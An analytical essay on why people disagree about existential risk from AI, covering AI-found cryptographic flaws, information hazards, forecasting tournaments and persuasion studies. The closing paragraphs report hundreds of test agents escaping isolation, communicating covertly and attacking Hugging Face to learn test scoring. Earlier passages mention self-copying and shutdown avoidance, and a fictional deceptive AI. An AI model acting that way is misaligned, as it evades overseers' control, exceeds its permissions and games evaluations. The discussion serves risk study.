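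On 2 December three US government bodies announced that AI companies had told them of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the three bodies also said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Eight large technology companies backed faster adoption. Paoletto notes in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA did not specify what the discoveries were or which systems they affected.

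Three days later Anthropic (2026) issued a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws lay in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. The companies said they had promptly told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries. They also said the newer methods did not share the weaknesses, and that they would finish moving their own systems to them in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

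The partial warning alarmed the public. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of seemingly mixed messages in which even cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how serious the threat was. Cryptocurrencies plunged and the shares of security firms soared. One US official said that people did not need to hoard food.

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the government and the companies left the public, security specialists and policymakers to work from "breadcrumbs". As he understands it, the people who know the details have sworn to keep them secret and would risk losing access to the biggest event in their field if they spoke. He worries that panic will push organisations into rushed upgrades that knock out important systems. Outside specialists tried to infer the hidden discovery from the list of methods that the NSA wanted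 operators to replace. As with Taylor's remark, a hint from someone who knew was enough to get capable people working on the problem. Officials could hardly have avoided giving this hint, since useful advice about what to protect is also a clue to what is weak.

Yet the warning did reach the people who most needed to act on it. The technology companies committed to the change, and at least one had received a private briefing. Everybody else could follow the advice without understanding the flaw, because the replacement already existed. Outsiders could also see that Anthropic and OpenAI were doing expensive work of their own sooner than planned, which companies seldom do for show. A warning about ASI comes with no tested replacement, so people who hear it have to decide whether to believe a much larger claim before they know what they would do about it.

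Outsiders could also learn something from Anthropic's silence. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had publicly described two earlier discoveries and said that neither affected any system in real use. The company published another set of findings on 30 November, and independent cryptographers judged that attack impractical. When a company that usually publishes such results announces that it has some and will not describe them, a reasonable observer becomes more worried. Outsiders learn less from silence about ASI, because people who warn of it have no comparable record of publishing their harmless scenarios and withholding the dangerous ones.

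The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of the field, defended careful disclosure but objected to slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), published the day before the joint statement, argued that people who find a flaw in a deployed system should take care over how they reveal it, since others need time to assess it and put defences in place. Her case against slowing the research was that an encryption method earns trust by surviving attack, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a stake in the subject, but the argument is standard among cryptographers.

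The NSA appears to have set a different limit. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the agency had already shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed that any further work require security clearances and give the agency a "first look" at the findings.

Goldwasser's distinction is sound for encryption because defenders who find a flaw first can do something about it. It is much less reassuring for a recipe for ruin, because finding one early would help only if it led to a defence. Otherwise, more people would simply know the recipe. In that case, the other half of the argument, that a discovery will not stay limited to a few people, becomes a reason for alarm.

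In a footnote to his 2026 talk, Nielsen raises another problem with keeping a danger among a small group. He cites Daniel Ellsberg, the military analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, who said that people given access to secrets first feel foolish for not having known, then come to think everyone without access is a fool, and finally become unable to learn from outsiders. Nielsen suspects this may be happening at the leading AI companies. If he is right, the insiders who know most about a hidden danger may also become the worst at hearing objections to how they handle it.

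### What Nielsen put in and left out

Nielsen has had to make these choices in his own talks. In April 2025 he built one around a biological scenario that he said was "not intended to convince anyone to be concerned about existential risk". In the scenario, a member of a doomsday cult asks an ASI to design a pandemic virus and help release it. Nielsen says almost nothing about how the ASI would do this. He mostly discusses the objections a sceptic would raise and how someone worried about the risk might reply.

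Nielsen uses the history of Aum Shinrikyo to answer the objection that nobody really wants to end the world. The group had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, many of them educated and some with scientific training. Its leaders at first only predicted an apocalypse, but after they failed to win political power in 1990, they set about causing one. Nielsen also responds to the objection that the information is already on the internet. He grants that this was a fair point about early AI systems, but says that drawing scattered results together is much of what an outstanding scientist does, and that AI systems are getting better at it.

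Nielsen thinks the strongest objection is that society has other defences. Governments can control laboratory equipment, companies can screen orders for genetic material, and the police can watch dangerous groups. He agrees that this approach has mostly worked, and doubts only that institutions can keep up if ASI makes discoveries much faster. A sceptic who accepted that such a virus was possible could still disagree with him about how well institutions would cope, and more biological detail would not settle that disagreement.

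In January 2026 Nielsen was more specific in front of a live audience, but he cut the section on particular pandemic agents from the published text because he saw "no good reason to collect and present such details in public". Collecting facts can be hazardous even when each is harmless alone. Similarly, Nielsen said that several moderately worrying scientific discoveries can combine into something much worse.

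Cutting the section weakened the argument less than one might expect. Nielsen had wanted it as a second example, after the Castle Bravo test, of people discovering destructive power they had not anticipated. He noted that the history of nuclear weapons could illustrate much the same pattern. A safer example is often enough to illustrate a general point. Leaving out the dangerous one weakens an argument more when a doubter questions whether one particular thing is possible.

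### How events unfold and how weapons work

AI 2027, the best-known public scenario about AI, is specific in a way that Nielsen's is not. Published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues, it follows a fictional company through the next few years, for much of the story month by month. The company's machines take over more and more of its research, China steals one of its models, and officials and executives argue over whether to keep using a system that seems to be deceiving them. The story has two endings. In the darker one, an AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. That passage is a few lines long, and no reader could learn from it how to make the weapons or the drones.

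Kokotajlo and colleagues describe in detail who decides what, which safeguards fail and how fast events unfold, but they say almost nothing about means, such as how anyone would make the weapon. The first paradox is mainly about means. A story about a committee that makes a bad decision under pressure is of little use to a terrorist, and it may help a government recognize that it has such a committee. But each added event makes a story easier to picture and less likely to come true exactly as told, so readers may find it more convincing than they should.

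When sceptics ask how exactly an AI would kill everyone, they are usually asking about the means it would use. Ricón found little writing on this step, and AI 2027 passes over it faster than any other. A sceptic can believe everything the scenario says about the company and the politicians and still doubt that its last few lines are possible. Cowen asks instead for a model, and Barnett and colleagues demand evidence from present systems, so more detail in a scenario would not satisfy them.

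Still, people who ask about means seldom need instructions. They usually want to know whether such a weapon could exist, whether it could reach everyone and what might stop it. The mirror life scientists answered questions like these at length, and could do so fairly safely because someone who knows that a mirror bacterium would be dangerous is still far from being able to make one. That gap is smaller for cheaper and simpler weapons. For a true recipe for ruin, a convincing demonstration that it would work might reveal most of what someone would need to make it.

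## What surveys, debates and experiments show about changing minds

### Intuitions that come from training

Nielsen's first notes attributed much of the disagreement about ASI to vibe, tribe and self-interest. Three months later, in December 2023, he gave a kinder explanation. Nobody is an expert on ASI, he wrote, just as nobody in the 18th century was an expert on cars, so people judge it by the fields they do know. Economists think about jobs and wealth, lawyers about liability, and security experts about new vulnerabilities. Physicists, chemists and biologists have often seen simple rules produce shocking results, such as nuclear chain reactions, so they learn to take seriously what may still be undiscovered in nature. He suspected that most other people take this much less seriously.

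Nielsen noticed that many of the firmest believers in the risk were also not experts in any relevant science and drew their intuitions from science fiction, where a story only has to be plausible. He added that people who understand a danger may know little about the defences against it. For example, experts on ancient climates often understood global warming well but knew rather little about capturing carbon.

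In 2024 Nielsen wrote that people's training gives them "bundles of intuition" that take thousands of hours to acquire. He suspected that many economists find existential risk unconvincing because, compared with physicists, they have little sense of what matter might be made to do. Physicists, in turn, often have weak intuitions about scarcity. If he is right, short arguments will do little to change minds. He declined to argue in detail that people will one day discover recipes for ruin, because that "would require conveying an entire culture".

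By April 2025 Nielsen was calling explanations based on self-interest "too glib". The co-founder of an AI company had told him, more or less, that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton was predicting doom to get rich and famous on the speaking circuit. Nielsen pointed out that Hinton could have made far more from shares in an AI company. Sceptics stand to gain money and power, but they have an even stronger interest in staying alive. Nielsen thought people disagreed mainly because they sincerely held different assumptions and needed different amounts of evidence. Some want direct proof, while others, including Nielsen, will act on rough arguments and deliberately oversimplified models.

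Later in the same talk he still gave self-interest some role, saying that capital reshapes people and aligns their beliefs with companies' short-term interests. The two explanations are compatible, because people can sincerely hold a belief that their salary encouraged.

Nielsen compares the debate over AI risk to the early dispute over climate change. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that adding carbon dioxide to the air would warm the planet. The physicist Knut Ångström objected that the gas already absorbed nearly all the heat it could, so adding more would make little difference. Nielsen says they disagreed because they believed different toy models. Satisfactory models began to appear in the 1950s and 1960s, and the modern consensus followed in the 1980s and 1990s, after much observation and improvement of the models.

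The parallel helps explain how capable people can disagree for decades without anyone being foolish or corrupt. But the argument between Arrhenius and Ångström took most of a century to settle, even though it was about an atmosphere that already existed and that later scientists could measure. Nielsen's weakly held guess in 2024 was that ASI was one to three decades away, which would leave much less time to settle the argument about its risks.

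### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether people who disagree about AI can reach agreement by arguing. Its first test was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. AI experts gave a median 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters (generalists with outstanding records of predicting world events) gave 0.38 per cent. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers blamed the format. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before, and that a couple of months was too little time to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions.

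In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time for each. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction below 1 per cent in the tournament. They also recruited 11 people, mostly recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. They defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

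Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. Participants read background material and argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with an opponent, and the two had to summarize each other's views. The sceptics could also question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere.

During the study, the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent among sceptics, while it fell from 25 to 20 per cent among concerned participants. The groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they still disagreed. *Risk Analysis* later published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

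The sceptics did little to cause even the small shift among the concerned. Six of the 11 lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4. One of them went from 60 per cent to 30, partly for this reason. This is an example of Nielsen's second paradox. These people moved closer to the sceptics' estimates because they thought the warnings were having an effect, without deciding that the technology itself was safer.

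Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes that would be resolved by 2030, and tested the most promising. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system that could copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

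The figure is so small partly because of arithmetic. Suppose someone puts the risk at 25 per cent and sees a one-in-five chance of a reassuring event that would cut the estimate to 6.2 per cent. If the event doesn't happen, the estimate should rise to 29.7 per cent, so the average, weighted by probability, is still 25. Anyone who expected the average to fall would already have lowered their estimate. So two people who agree on how likely an event is cannot expect it to bring them closer on average, and a crux helps only if they also disagree about what will happen. The 5 per cent is therefore poor evidence that nothing could change these people's minds, since an unlikely event might change their estimates a lot.

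The sceptics usually found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous abilities. They doubted arguments with many steps and tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, as humans did on most continents, less intelligent ones often die out. These differences support Nielsen's 2025 account, in which people differ in their assumptions and in how much they trust rough models.

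The two groups also differed on which questions were most informative. For the concerned group, these were about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue human aims, and for the sceptics, they were about lethal technologies and machines seeking power. One of the main disputes was whether killing everyone would still be hard for an advanced AI, and Nielsen's first paradox applies to this question. But many other disagreements, such as how quickly AI will develop and how well society will respond, have nothing to do with secrets.

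People on both sides also said they would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds, which fits Nielsen's early impression that people's views shift when their friends' views do. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is a good one, because if people whose judgement you trust have become worried, they have probably learned something.

The study compared mostly generalist forecasters with AI specialists, so it does not directly test whether physicists and economists have different intuitions. Data from the 2022 tournament offer a little evidence. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) examines a kind of catastrophe with no obvious connection to AI. The third of respondents most worried about AI gave this catastrophe a 0.14 per cent chance by 2100, and the third least worried gave it 0.01 per cent. If worry about AI came only from knowing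 about AI, the two groups should not differ like this. A trained respect for nature's surprises might explain the difference, as Nielsen would expect, but so might general pessimism.

The same work argues that the experts are more likely to be too pessimistic than the superforecasters are to be too optimistic, partly because forecasters who are generally too optimistic get corrected when their ordinary predictions fail. This is a fair point about temperament, but it is less reassuring about extinction, since no forecaster has ever been corrected on that question.

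*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars in other disputes how their collaborations had gone. About 34 per cent reported some change of belief, 24 per cent reported none, and about 41 per cent gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated". Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, so stubbornness in the AI project needs no explanation specific to superintelligence. However, the project's participants were also at a disadvantage compared with scholars who can run an experiment together.

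*Why They Disagree* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by examining the arguments that leading optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast. It concludes that they disagree mainly about causes and predictions, and much less about moral values. This fits Nielsen's view that people sincerely hold different assumptions, but it cannot rule out self-interest, since someone with shares to protect would also talk about causes and predictions.

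### What AI experts know and what they read

If people disagree because they know different things, teaching them might help. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics and most of the rest engineers or safety researchers. Their opinions fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, thought others overstated catastrophic risks and believed humans could always switch off a misbehaving system. The other saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

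Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Only 21 per cent knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. This is the idea that machines with very different goals would tend to adopt the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. People who knew the safety literature were more worried. Fifteen per cent of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, thought people could always just turn an AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

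Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not having read the research. But it is just as likely that worry leads people to read it, and the sample included safety researchers, who read it for their work. Familiarity with instrumental convergence also accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks (a correlation of -0.23). The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration are a better test of what reading does, since they spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and hardly changed their minds.

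Field also ran an experiment in which respondents rated nine statements about AI, read one of four short texts chosen at random, and rated the statements again. In one text, Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, summarized the fear that machines will pursue the wrong goals. Another came from *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, the technologist Bill Joy's warning about several technologies. The third was a vivid, emotional scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, included for comparison, was a WIRED article about preventing the malicious use of AI that didn't mention superhuman machines or extinction.

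Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but Field found no statistically significant effect of any text, and the vivid one did no better than the others. Readers rated Russell's text the most convincing. One respondent complained that one reading offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

The sample was too small to show that vividness makes no difference. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, and a study with groups that small has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least roughly 0.85 of a standard deviation. On Field's five-point scale, that is about a whole point when comparing only final answers, and perhaps somewhat less when comparing how far each person moved. Few people would expect five minutes' reading to shift an expert that far. The experiment also didn't test the first paradox, because Aschenbrenner's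 scenario dramatizes events without giving working details of how a catastrophe would happen, and an ethical experiment could hardly include a text that gave them.

### An evening at Harvard

A public talk in 2026 apparently had more success. On 11 March, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the case he and Yudkowsky make in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, asking for example whether language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. Audience questions followed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

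They asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The answers were therefore conditional forecasts, which largely avoid the second paradox. The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band. This overstates the change because answers could move only by whole bands. The average rose by about six percentage points, from 50.5 to 56.9, and 54 of the 89 respondents did not change their answer.

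People who knew little about the subject beforehand were the most likely to change their estimates. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 60 per cent raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22 per cent raised theirs and 3 per cent lowered them. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimates, and 20 per cent lowered them. But that 20 per cent is only two people, and if each had been equally likely to go up or down, there would be a one in four chance of both going down.

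Kestin and Soares acknowledge that their audience was self-selected. Before the talk, 93 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Only half of the roughly 180 people who came answered both surveys, and those who skipped the second may have been less impressed.

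The study also had no control group, such as a similar audience that heard a sceptic or a talk on something else, so we can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of spending an hour in a room full of worried people. Some respondents may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, although the survey was anonymous. Soares, the speaker, co-wrote both the book and the study, so he had an obvious interest in the result, though the paper reports the experts' fall as prominently as the newcomers' rise.

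Still, the contrast between newcomers and experts is plausible, and it suggests that the difficulty Nielsen describes lies mostly with people who already know the arguments and have made up their minds. People without a settled opinion can shift a good deal in an hour, and Soares did not need to give his audience a recipe for ruin to change their views. Nobody followed up with the audience, though, so the change may have faded within a week, and a good talk by a sceptic might have reversed it.

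### Events short of a catastrophe

In December 2024 Nielsen wrote that the dispute seemed difficult to resolve "except through enactment of an actual catastrophe". A few months later he described a long email exchange with an acquaintance he greatly respected, in which neither could prove what they instinctively believed. Nielsen expected that they would find out who was wrong when artificial superintelligence arrived, and he hoped that he was.

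Some people changed their minds in 2026 without a catastrophe. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published that November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics.

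Patel changed his mind about when such machines will arrive, which is a different question from whether they will kill everyone. In the 2023 collaboration, the two groups gave almost the same probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median of 90 per cent among sceptics and 88 per cent among concerned participants. Their estimates of the probability of catastrophe still differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Progress in many AI abilities, a favourite subject of public argument, was also found to be a weak crux.

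Progress in mathematics could still matter to some sceptics. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance of some very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, not far below the concerned group's 40 per cent. Sceptics who are calm about this century only because they expect slow change should worry more if it speeds up, but those who doubt that machines would want to kill people, or could, would have no reason to.

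Forecasts of AI's abilities can at least be scored. In the 2022 tournament, the experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, five years before the experts' date and ten years before the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much a good record on questions like this should increase trust in a group's estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100.

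The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, bears more directly on danger. In July 2026 OpenAI agents attacked it during a test of their hacking skills. According to METR's investigation that August, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". The attack was a real demonstration of the general kind that sceptics had asked for, though not quite the event in the 2023 crux, which concerned machines that copy themselves and avoid being shut down.

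The incident in which hundreds of agents escaped their restrictions need not lead the two sides to agree. A worried observer can point out that the agents did it for something as trivial as a test score. A sceptic who thinks, like Barnett and colleagues, that trouble will arrive in manageable stages can reply that people noticed, investigated and survived.
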